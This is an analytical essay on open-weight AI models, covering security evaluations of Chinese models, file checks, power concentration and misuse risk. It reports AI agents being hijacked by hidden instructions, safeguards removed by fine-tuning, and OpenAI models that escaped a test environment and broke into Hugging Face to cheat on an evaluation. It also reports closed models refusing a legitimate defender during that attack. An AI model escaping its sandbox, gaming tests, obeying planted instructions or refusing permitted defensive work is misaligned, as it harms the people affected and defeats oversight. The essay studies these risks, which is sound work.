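Ordinary tests can find the best-documented faults in Chinese models, although the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that the models' behaviour may also differ in ways such tests miss. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that DeepSeek's were much easier to subvert. One weakness was agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, a website or other material that an AI agent reads while working. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than agents on American frontier models to follow such instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

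R1-0528 also complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when the testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many false or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, however, the newer V3.1 did so in only 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones on one set of questions.

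CAISI is not a neutral judge. The announcement of its results quotes the Commerce Secretary, who oversees it, saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. But other people can download the same models and check, and several have run their own political tests. The German company Aleph Alpha asked models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot about 967 sensitive topics and judged only 17% to 41% of the answers balanced, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). Those results look far worse than CAISI's, but Aleph Alpha also marked models down for refusing or changing the subject. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) found more mixed results. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and listed the main documented areas of abuse.

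A model's answers can vary greatly with the language of the question. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. A tester who worked only in English would have greatly underestimated how censored the model is in Chinese.

Later tests show no consistent improvement or decline among Chinese models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models and allowed help with developing cyberattacks. But the model seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models. A joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 also attempted cyberattacks when asked. In a letter to the Commerce Department, Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) quotes an outside researcher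 who concluded that Kimi K3 lacks the guardrails to stop it from cheating or escaping its test environment.

### Did openness help to find these faults?

Testers mostly did not need the weights to find these faults. Hosted access is enough to measure hijacking, refusals and political slant, and CAISI included closed models such as GPT-5 in the same comparison.

Kimi K3 helps show how much access to the weights adds to an evaluation. The British and American institutes published their results on 23 July 2026, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights, so they presumably relied on hosted access. That was enough to find an obvious fault, weak safeguards, but not to examine the model thoroughly. The way the model was hosted limited them to a selection of their tests, and they based their overall estimate of its cyber ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

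Openness was more useful afterwards, because other people could rerun tests on the same model and try to repair it. Nous Research, an American laboratory, retrained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B to remove its political slant and released the result as Arete-27B. Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba's AI to say things China usually censors* reports that answers containing propaganda fell from 22% to 1% after training on about 53 million tokens, which takes little compute. These figures come from Nous Research's own evaluation, and a model that gives few propaganda answers to questions about Tiananmen Square could still have other faults. Cybernews cites a study by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code under certain conditions, and retraining on political questions may or may not change that.

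Because retraining is cheap, anyone can put a slant into a model as easily as Nous Research took one out. Someone who downloads a repaired model must trust whoever repaired it and make sure that the file really came from them.

### What file checks prove

A file hash is a strong kind of checksum. SHA-256, a common method, reduces the whole file to a 256-bit code, and changing even one of the billions of weights will in practice produce a different code. If a user's copy gives the same hash that the developer published, the user can be confident that nobody altered the file on the way.

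A hash is only as reliable as its source. An attacker who takes over a download page can replace the file and post a matching hash beside it. A digital signature gives better protection, because only the holder of the developer's secret key can produce it. Many people also use compressed versions made by other users, which never match the original hash, even when nobody has tampered with them.

Microsoft notes that an attacker can hide malicious code in a model file so that the code runs when a user loads the model. Some older file formats allow this because they can contain instructions as well as numbers. Newer formats, such as safetensors, store only the weights and a description of how to arrange them, so loading the file should not run any code. These formats do not protect a user who also runs separate programs that came with the model.

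None of these checks tests how the model behaves. A backdoor consists of ordinary numbers, so a backdoored model can have a valid signature, a matching hash and a safe format. If the developer trained on poisoned data, a matching hash confirms only that the user received the same poisoned model the developer released.

### Do users act on what inspectors find?

CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Most of that growth came before CAISI published its findings, so it does not show that users ignore warnings. Some users may also have read about the faults and reasonably decided that they did not matter. A company that uses a model to sort invoices can tolerate odd answers about Taiwan, though it should worry if an email can hijack its agent.

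Many people cannot act on a warning about a model because they do not know they are using it. Rakuten AI 3.0, launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model with some government funding, was built on DeepSeek V3. People discovered this in its configuration files, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Openness helped, since a company that offered only hosted access could have kept those files private. But an ordinary Rakuten customer who read about DeepSeek's weaknesses would have had no reason to connect them with a Japanese product.

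Repairs to open-weight models also spread slowly, because the developer can only publish a new version and hope that people switch. The provider of a closed model can protect every customer by installing a fix once. People who built products on the old version of an open model have to test everything again, and some will never hear about the problem. This seems to be the weakest part of the argument for trusting open models, since even excellent inspection does not help people who keep running the faulty version.

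### Can published models build trust between governments?

A government that downloads a rival's model can check the developer's claims itself. CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud-based chips with the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's benchmark results to make sure it had set the model up correctly. It then ran tests DeepSeek had not reported, including some that are not public, and V4 Pro did worse than DeepSeek's figures suggested.

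Any other government could download the same weights and check CAISI's work, although it would need its own tests to replace the private ones. That could help countries that do not fully trust either Washington or Beijing. According to Just Security, the United States and nine other governments already share methods for evaluating models.

But a foreign government that inspects a model learns only about that model. It cannot tell whether the developer is keeping a stronger one private, what happened during training, or what the developer has supplied to its own country's armed forces. Its tests also show only the minimum the model can do, because someone else may find a way to get more out of it. And given the evidence on backdoors, the government cannot rule out that someone planted one, however long it searches.

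Chinese developers reveal little about what happens inside their laboratories. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many withhold details of their internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policy. Chinese rules require companies to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Z.ai published a list of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, but the list later disappeared from its website, where the company now says that future findings will go through state databases. American law does not require full public disclosure either, though OpenAI and Anthropic have recently described several incidents involving their own agents.

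American officials can therefore study every published Chinese model and still worry about the ones they cannot see. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many people in Washington still fear China has some secret advantage, even though evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones. Chinese officials can learn even less by inspecting models directly, because the leading American companies do not publish the weights of their best models. If China adopts the export restrictions it proposed in October 2026, foreign governments may no longer be able to download its most advanced models either.

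## Do open weights keep AI from being concentrated in a few hands?

Open weights could matter even to people who never inspect a model, because they affect who controls the technology. Supporters argue that control of the best models gives a few companies or officials economic and political power over everyone who depends on those models. They say that publishing the weights spreads this power, because other people gain the same capability and can afford to use it.

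The claim about control is the easiest to accept. A company that sells hosted access to a model can raise its price, change its terms or close an account. Its government can also order it to do so, as Anthropic's foreign customers found in June 2026. These decisions matter more as people rely on AI for more of their work.

It is less clear that publishing weights gives others the same capability as the leading companies. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* puts Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 within three points of Claude Fable 5, at a much lower cost per task. *Kimi K3*, the description Moonshot AI published with the model, reports more mixed results. K3 beat Fable 5 on a test of graduate-level science, 93.5% to 92.6%, but trailed it on a harder exam of expert knowledge, 43.5% to 53.3%. Moonshot ran many of the tests itself, and Anthropic has released newer models since.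 The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* cites CAISI's May 2026 estimate that Chinese models trailed the American leaders by about eight months.

An eight-month lag matters a great deal if whoever holds the best model can use the lead to gain a permanent advantage, though it hardly matters to a company that uses a model to sort invoices.

### The political version

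*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) discusses the risk of a permanent gain of this kind. People who seize power illegally have always needed help from soldiers, officials and others, any of whom might refuse. Sufficiently capable AI could do much of their work instead. The paper describes three dangers: AI systems openly loyal to a head of state or company, systems given secret loyalties during development, and a small group with exclusive access to capabilities useful in a coup, such as hacking or military planning.

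Open weights help mostly with exclusive access. If the legislature, the courts and the opposition have a model about as good as the president's, they can use it to detect a plot and organise against it. Davidson and colleagues ask developers to share capabilities with several independent parties, and to disclose their use of computing power and what their models can do. Their main recommendations do not include publishing weights, and a developer could do everything they ask through hosted access.

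Some of their other recommendations are hard to combine with publishing model weights. They want models to refuse to help with a coup, and they want security strong enough that nobody can use a version without those limits. A general with his own copy of an open-weight model can train the refusals out of it, and no provider can notice. Open weights therefore weaken one safeguard against a coup while strengthening another. Much depends on whether the people resisting the coup can run as much AI as the people attempting it, which depends largely on hardware.

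### What it costs to run Kimi K3

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot stores most of them in four bits, or half a byte, each:

2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes = 1,400 gigabytes

Nvidia's H200, a widely used accelerator (a chip specialised for AI calculations), has 141 gigabytes of memory. At 1,400 gigabytes, K3 would need at least ten H200s just to hold its weights, before counting any working memory. The actual files total 1.56 terabytes, according to the cloud company Hyperstack, because the format adds a shared scaling number for each block of weights. Holding them takes at least 12 H200s, and in practice 16, since servers usually hold eight.

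K3 uses only a small part of its weights for each token. Moonshot divided most of the weights into 896 groups called experts, and the model uses 16 of them per token, so only about 104 billion weights take part in the calculation. This saves a lot of computation, but all the experts still have to be kept in memory because the next token may need different ones.

In July, a user posting on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page described running K3 on two servers with eight H200 GPUs each. The weights took up about 103 gigabytes of memory on each GPU. The remaining memory could hold about 309,000 tokens of text in progress, less than a third of K3's nominal limit of one million. The first program the user tried had a memory bug and never worked. The second produced 16.8 tokens a second for a single request and 147 a second in total for 54 simultaneous requests, and the total was still rising.

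Hosted access to K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens when the weights came out, according to Willison (2026). At that price, the output of the 16 cards was worth

147 × 3,600 × $15 / 1,000,000 ≈ $7.94 an hour

or about 50 cents per card. The table below compares the options. It assumes that an H200 costs $3 an hour to rent, or $35,000 to buy with its share of the server, and that a bought card lasts four years. Real prices vary, but they would have to be very different to change the ranking.

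| Option | Approximate cost per month | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted K3, light use | $150 | 10 million output tokens |
| Hosted K3, heavy use | $5,700 | 381 million output tokens |
| Buying 16 H200s for K3 | $11,700, before electricity and staff | The same 381 million tokens, at the measured speed |
| Renting 16 H200s for K3 | $34,600 | The same 381 million tokens |
| Renting one H200 for a model with 27 billion weights | $2,200 | Sole use of a much smaller model |

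The comparison is a little unfair to people who run their own copy, because it leaves out what hosts charge for input. For an AI agent that reads five tokens for every one it writes, hosted use would cost $30, not $15, per million tokens written. At that rate, heavy hosted use would cost about as much as buying the cards, provided the extra reading did not slow them down. K3 also runs faster on newer chips designed for its four-bit format. Still, someone who rents 16 H200s at $3 an hour each needs about 890 output tokens a second, day and night, to match the hosted price on output alone. A law firm with fifty staff cannot keep its machines that busy the way a host with thousands of customers can.

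A small open model is much easier to own. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so it fits on one H200. Compressed to half a byte per weight, it shrinks to 13.5 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming card. Other models fall in between. Alpha Insights' *Kimi K2.5* reports that one enthusiast ran K3's predecessor, which has a trillion weights, on two top-end Mac desktops at 24 tokens a second.

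So it is partly true that others can afford the capability. Individuals can afford to own a small model, and some can afford a large one that is a generation old. A bank, a university or a ministry could find half a million dollars for K3. Nearly everyone else will pay a host, as Thunder Compute's *Kimi K3* advises most teams to do. For a ministry, owning may well be worth the higher cost, because nobody can then cut off the model or read what its staff type into it.

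### Computing power, data and distribution

Widder, West and Whittaker (2023) argue in *Open (For Business)* that publishing models does little to spread power as long as a few large companies control the other things an AI business needs, including computing power, data and the means of reaching customers.

Their point about computing power is even stronger than the cost of one copy suggests. A company or government with 100,000 H200s could run 6,250 copies of K3 at 16 cards each, while a newspaper with 16 could run one. Using the same weights, the company or government could read every document in a country's archives while the newspaper worked through a single leak. According to National Law Review, the US and China together have about 90% of the computing power behind frontier models.

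Training data also remain scarce. NVIDIA's model catalogue lists the size, collection and labelling of K3's training data as "undisclosed", so a competitor cannot repeat the training. Some contracts also restrict learning from the model's answers. Databricks, a data company that serves Kimi models, forbids its customers to use the models or their output to build anything that competes with Kimi.

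Most people find open models through Hugging Face. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Nvidia had confirmed it was buying the site for $12.93 billion and had promised to keep it open. Even if Nvidia keeps that promise, the dominant seller of AI chips will own the main source of models to run on them.

NVIDIA and the other signatories of the July letter reply that open weights create competition among cloud companies and applications as well as among developers. Several hosts can offer the same model, so a customer can switch hosts without rewriting much code. That should push prices down towards the cost of running the model and prevent lock-in, where a customer stays with a bad supplier because leaving would cost too much.

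K3 is a disappointing example of this. Willison found seven hosts offering it on OpenRouter on the day the weights appeared, most at Moonshot's own price. This is probably because of Moonshot's licence, which requires any company that sells access to models to have a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over any 12 months. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. First-day prices do not show where competition will lead, but a host that needs the developer's permission is in a poor position to undercut the developer's price.

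The reply works better for models with permissive licences. GLM-5.2's MIT licence, for example, lets anyone with the hardware sell access to the model. If Z.ai doubled its price, customers could use the same model through another host. Competition among hosts therefore depends on the licence as much as on the weights. Both Z.ai and Moonshot tightened their licences in 2026.

### Prices and usage

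Open models are often much cheaper than closed ones. ITC.ua's *Китайские ИИ-модели захватили 61% глобального рынка* reports that in February 2026 the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 cost $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.10 per million output tokens, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5 and $25. Claude was therefore about 17 times as expensive for input and 23 times for output. An OpenRouter employee told CNBC that Chinese open models are generally 60% to 90% cheaper. According to The Decoder, which reported on the interview, the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive says this saves millions.

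List prices overstate some savings, because a weaker model may need more tokens or more attempts to finish the same job. They also don't show how much of the price difference is due to openness, since Chinese companies might charge less than Anthropic even if they kept their weights secret.

Developers have noticed the prices. Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* analysed a year of OpenRouter's public data and found that monthly use grew from about 21 trillion tokens in September 2025 to over 380 trillion in August 2026. Chinese models took a lasting lead around 19 March 2026 and reached nearly two-thirds of use in July. Free offers explain little of that lead, since free Chinese models made up only about 10% of traffic. DeepSeek had the largest share over the year, at 16.8%, followed by Anthropic at 12.1%. France's Mistral had 0.6%.

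Headline figures from OpenRouter can mislead because they often count only the leading models. ITC.ua, for example, described 61% in its headline as the Chinese share of the global market, but it is the Chinese share of the ten most popular models on OpenRouter alone. The Chinese models in that top ten processed 5.3 trillion of the 12.1 trillion tokens on the whole platform that week, or 44%.

The same problem probably affects later counts. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gives a total of 172 trillion tokens for the week of 5 to 11 October, with 86.74 trillion for Chinese models and 18.97 trillion for American ones. Those two figures leave out more than a third of the total. The five leading Chinese models alone account for about 82 trillion, so the national figures most likely cover only the top-ranked models. For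 the week to 22 November, Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives Chinese models 111.16 trillion of 210 trillion tokens, or 53%. If that figure also covers only the leading models, the true Chinese share was higher.

These numbers do not show that use has become widely spread. A single model, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, processed 41 trillion tokens in that October week, almost a quarter of the platform's total. Token counts are also a poor measure of economic importance. At the February prices, a company selling MiniMax's output had to sell 23 tokens to earn what Anthropic earned from one.

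Journal du Net warns that OpenRouter's data omits the purchases many companies make directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or through the big cloud platforms. The data also leaves out everyone who runs a model on their own machines. This second gap matters most for the concentration argument, because those are the users who have become independent of a provider.

Hugging Face's download counts come closer to measuring ownership. National Law Review reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have passed one billion downloads and are the starting point for about 40% of new derivative models on the site. But automated systems may download the same file repeatedly, and a company that downloads a model once can serve a million customers with it. Many derivatives may have no users. If the 40% figure is roughly right, it supports both sides of the argument, because thousands of people can adapt an advanced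 model, but a large share of them start from one company's work.

### National control

Governments make their own version of the concentration argument, which they usually call AI sovereignty. At the G7 summit in June 2026, President Macron of France warned of the damage if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next.

Few governments expect to produce all their AI technology themselves. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo that draws on a June 2026 workshop with the Carnegie Endowment, suggests that "AI agency" would be a better name for their goal, which is to be able to make choices in their own interest while the United States and China dominate the technology. Governments are likely to combine guaranteed access to foreign models with some domestic capacity in case that access fails. Modifying foreign open models is one way to build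 that capacity. A country can also adapt an open model to languages that the big developers neglect.

Several countries have already built national models on open ones, and their experience shows the limits of this approach. National Law Review reports that the United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Qwen and that Singapore moved its flagship model, SEA-LION, to a Qwen base. American models underlie more than a third of the national projects that start from an open model. South Korea has been stricter, and reportedly dropped the internet company Naver from its national programme for using parts that others had pre-trained.

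A fallback of this kind only needs to be good enough for the job. According to Stanford FSI, the unresolved question for national plans is which uses need a frontier model, and governments have often not worked this out. A tax office that answers letters could probably keep going with a two-year-old open model. A cyber defence agency facing attackers with the newest models may not be able to, so countries may still bargain with Washington for access to closed models.

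The memo also discusses a "third stack", in which middle powers would use open models and varied hardware to avoid depending on either superpower. They would have to agree on common standards and buy together, and Washington might try to divide them with bilateral deals. For now, even well-funded national projects mostly run on Nvidia's chips.

### Dependence on the companies that train

Another objection is that open weights only shift dependence to the few companies that can afford to train a large model and give it away. Most of these companies are now Chinese. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, quoted by ITC.ua, estimates that about 80% of startups using open models run on Chinese ones. According to Stanford figures cited by National Law Review, American organisations released 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese organisations released 35, and no other country released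 more than eight.

This dependence is milder than dependence on a hosted service. If Alibaba went bankrupt, every downloaded copy of Qwen would still work, and users could keep fine-tuning it. Customers of a closed model would lose access to it if its provider shut down.

But users of open models still depend on someone else for the next one. Developers can stop releasing models whenever it is no longer profitable, and Meta already withholds its most advanced ones. Governments can also stop releases, as China's draft export controls might. A company with a downloaded copy of K3 would be left with a model that fell further behind each month. It could not train a replacement, and fine-tuning the old copy would be a poor substitute.

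More publishers would reduce this risk, especially if they answered to different governments. Nvidia's planned Nemotron 4 family would help somewhat, and so would a stronger Mistral. Public funding for training would also help, since a publicly funded laboratory has less need to earn back the cost through a licence. The underlying problem would remain, because training a frontier model is expensive. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, written before 2025, already put the leading companies' spending on developing and running such models in the tens of billions of dollars.

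### Who profits from openness

Nvidia and some other supporters of open weights sell what people need to run them. Dell, which sells servers, and Microsoft, which rents out computing power, also signed the July letter. When models are free, customers have more money left for hardware, and more of them want to buy it. The letter also asks the government to expand access to computing power for startups and researchers, which would bring the same companies more business.

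That is a good reason to check their claims, especially those about competition. The signatories warn against leaving critical technology "in the hands of a few providers", but they mean providers of closed models and give no similar warning about chips. If fifty open models all run on one company's hardware, concentration has moved from models to chips. Nvidia could in principle gain more power from that arrangement than any single model developer loses.

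A commercial motive does not make the argument false, however. Developers of closed models profit when governments restrict open ones, so almost everyone with money at stake has a reason to exaggerate. Cheap models can benefit customers as well as Nvidia, and Lindy has saved money by using them.

### The value of being able to leave

The strongest part of the concentration argument is about bargaining power. CSIS compares open weights to the technical data that the US Army needs to maintain its aircraft. In its nearly $70 billion programme for a new assault aircraft, the Army turned down a bid that was $3.6 billion cheaper because the bidder did not fully meet its requirements for an open design. It chose a company that would hand over the complete maintenance data, so that it would not depend on one supplier for repairs. With an open-weight model, the Pentagon could likewise hire any competent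 contractor to retrain or repair the system. It would also have more leverage in negotiations with closed developers, even if it ended up buying from one.

Smaller customers get some of the same benefit. They do not need to own 16 accelerators to have a credible alternative, as long as several hosts may lawfully run the model. This limits the power of closed developers to set prices and cut customers off, but the limit would disappear if nobody published competitive weights.

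Publishing weights does not put ordinary people on an equal footing with large companies and governments, because the other things that make AI powerful are still very unequally shared. Open weights also can't be relied on to prevent a coup, since a group with far more hardware could remove the published model's refusals and use it on a much larger scale. The protection lasts only if somebody keeps publishing new models, because a downloaded model that is a good alternative to this year's closed models will be a poor one in a few years.

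## Which harms become harder to prevent once weights are public?

Anyone who downloads a model, whether a law firm or a criminal, can keep it whatever the developer or a government later decides. This is the critics' main objection to open weights, and it is more serious for some harms than for others. Someone who wants to grow a virus or break into a hospital's network needs more than a model, and the model may be the easiest part to get.

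### What a developer gives up

A developer that publishes weights can no longer recall the model, see how people use it, or keep its safeguards in place.

The developer can stop some new downloads by deleting its own copy and asking Hugging Face to do the same. But Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that this doesn't affect existing copies, which users can keep sharing over peer-to-peer networks. If someone discovers six months after release that a model is unexpectedly good at planning poisonings, even a warning from the developer could do harm, because poisoners would learn from it which version to keep.

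The developer also can no longer notice when one user asks forty questions about the same pathogen. Hosting companies know which models they serve, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them, but nobody monitors a model run on a private machine.

Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards, or download a version from which someone has deliberately removed them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of these versions, including hundreds based on OpenAI's gpt-oss. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who removed protections even from a closed model, using the developer's own fine-tuning service. It adds that removal is far cheaper when the weights are public, and that nobody can then reverse it.

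### Marginal risk

None of this shows how much harm a particular release will cause. A model that explains how anthrax spreads adds little if an encyclopaedia already explains it. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Nobody can measure either quantity precisely, but the subtraction forces people to say what they are comparing the release with. Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into six steps, which they adapted from the way computer-security specialists analyse threats:

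1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, compared with older tools and with closed models.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the addition, perhaps by using AI themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

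Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier analyses of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. Those six could not show on their own that open models had made anything more dangerous, though they were not necessarily wrong. Part of the disagreement over open weights arose because people were addressing different steps. One side would show that a model gave accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and the other would reply that the information was already online.

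The framework can also count against release. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues found that open models posed a considerable marginal risk of non-consensual sexual images of real people. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but an image model fine-tuned on one person's photographs let users with no skill produce them. Some of these models run on a phone, so stopping their spread is hardly feasible. Defenders can still act against people who distribute models built for this purpose, and websites can take the images down.

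The framework does not weigh a release's benefits against its risks, and it cannot cover a harm that nobody has thought of yet.

### A cyber case: finding flaws in software

One case Kapoor and colleagues examined was the use of open models to find software flaws automatically. Attackers, from lone hackers to states, already had good tools for this, including programs that feed software masses of odd input until it crashes. They also have an advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them. Defenders respond by building in layers, so that one flaw does not open the whole system, and by paying outsiders to report flaws.

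In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for software flaws with open models. They also doubted that closed providers could do much to stop it, because security teams routinely search for flaws and a provider can't easily tell who is asking. Defenders could use the same models and had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and colleagues therefore judged the marginal risk low, provided that defenders kept their access to the best tools and used them.

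Before publishing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which assumed an attacker with technical skill and a seven-figure computing budget who could not have trained such a model from scratch. OpenAI's researchers removed the refusals from the larger gpt-oss model and trained one version to be as capable as possible at hacking and another at biology. Developers of open models had usually reported only how often the released version refuses dangerous requests, which reveals little about what it can do after an attacker modifies it.

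The researchers trained the hacking version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. On professional-level challenges it had not seen, it did slightly better than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. It scored lower than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below "High", the risk level at which a model would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. In five simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints.

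Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. A patient attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but probably not when trying to stay unnoticed inside a live network.

The reasons for these failures are less reassuring than the scores. The model mostly failed because it managed its time badly, mishandled its tools or abandoned a promising approach too soon. Developers are trying to fix these weaknesses anyway because paying customers dislike them, so later open models should be better at hacking even if nobody trains them for it.

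By the summer of 2026 the low rating looked out of date. British and American government testers had found that Moonshot's open Kimi K3 attempted cyberattacks when asked, and OpenAI's models had broken into a real company. The breached company's experience also tested the assumption that defenders would keep access to the best tools.

### The defender that closed models refused to help

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did* reports that, according to OpenAI, the models were looking for information that would help them cheat in an evaluation. Hugging Face did not know at first who was attacking it.

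Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Yacine Jernite, the company's head of machine learning, told CNBC that this failed because the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then switched to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, which Jernite says helped them contain the attack very quickly. They ran the model on the company's own machines, so neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials had to leave its systems. Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before an incident.

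This is good evidence that safeguards can fail a legitimate user in an emergency. It also shows that an open model can help in one, which supporters of open weights could previously only argue in theory. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told CNA, in *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, that restricting defenders puts them at a disadvantage when attackers can still get capable models.

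One incident cannot show how often this happens, whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall, or what would have happened without GLM-5.2. The staff might have managed with other tools, but more slowly. Hugging Face is also an unusual victim because its business is built on open models and it employs experts in running them. Few hospitals have staff who could set one up during an attack.

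CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks. The same weakness in its safeguards may also have made it useful to defenders, because a model that seldom checks whether a user is attacking or defending will help with both.

Closed developers have a possible remedy that does not require publishing their weights. CNA reports that OpenAI afterwards brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, which lets approved security teams use capabilities that the ordinary service blocks. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, argued that American developers should control who gets which capability instead of removing their safeguards. That would help defenders who have applied in advance. A small company that had never heard of the programme would still have its requests refused during an attack, and a company that cannot send its passwords to an outside provider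 would still need a model it could run itself.

### A biological case: a novice making a known virus

In biology, the most discussed threat is a person with little laboratory training trying to produce a known virus. Scientific papers already describe much of the work, and Kapoor and colleagues cite two early studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for an attack. Information may not be the main obstacle. An attacker also has to obtain materials and do delicate work by hand, and companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders.

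OpenAI's worst-case test therefore covers only part of the threat. The biology version of gpt-oss could browse the web, and the researchers trained it on biology questions and on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and below it on the other three. In tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with browsing. The gpt-oss model was still worse than human experts at working out why a procedure had gone wrong.

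OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the results and decided that even the modified model did not reach High capability in biology or hacking. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. OpenAI therefore judged the marginal risk to be small, though not zero.

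The comparison with other open models probably exaggerated what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI did not give those models the same hostile training. But OpenAI may have underestimated the absolute danger, because its researchers had limited training data and fairly simple tools, and an attacker might find better ones. OpenAI was also judging its own product, and it compared gpt-oss with o3 rather than with ChatGPT Agent, a more dangerous closed product that it had already begun treating as High in biology.

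Question-and-answer tests cannot show whether a novice could do the work with real cells. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with a randomised trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Participants worked alone, with a harmless virus, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group anyone was in.

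| Result | With AI models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 people (5.2%) | 5 people (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The group with AI did get further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, and it grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Pooling the evidence from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This range is consistent with AI modestly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it.

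The trial does not rule out that AI helps. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. In the researchers' model, the upper end of the range for the AI group's success rate on those tasks was 2.35 times the internet group's rate. At that rate, about 15 in every hundred novices would succeed instead of six or seven, a serious increase if the virus were dangerous.

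The models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences, and neither group rated any single AI model as more helpful than YouTube. Participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. These findings suggest that the effect was small partly because novices lacked the practical skill to use good advice or the knowledge to recognise bad advice. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, and people are getting better at using AI.

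The trial is only indirect evidence about open weights, because all the models were closed. The companies had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions, so participants had roughly what they would get from an equally capable open model with weak safeguards. But the models dated from mid-2025, and open models usually catch up with closed ones within about a year. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. They also supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

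### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If users can remove a model's refusals, a developer might do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, using models with 6.9 billion weights. They removed documents that might teach a model about biological weapons from the training data, trained a model from scratch on the rest, and compared it with one trained on everything.

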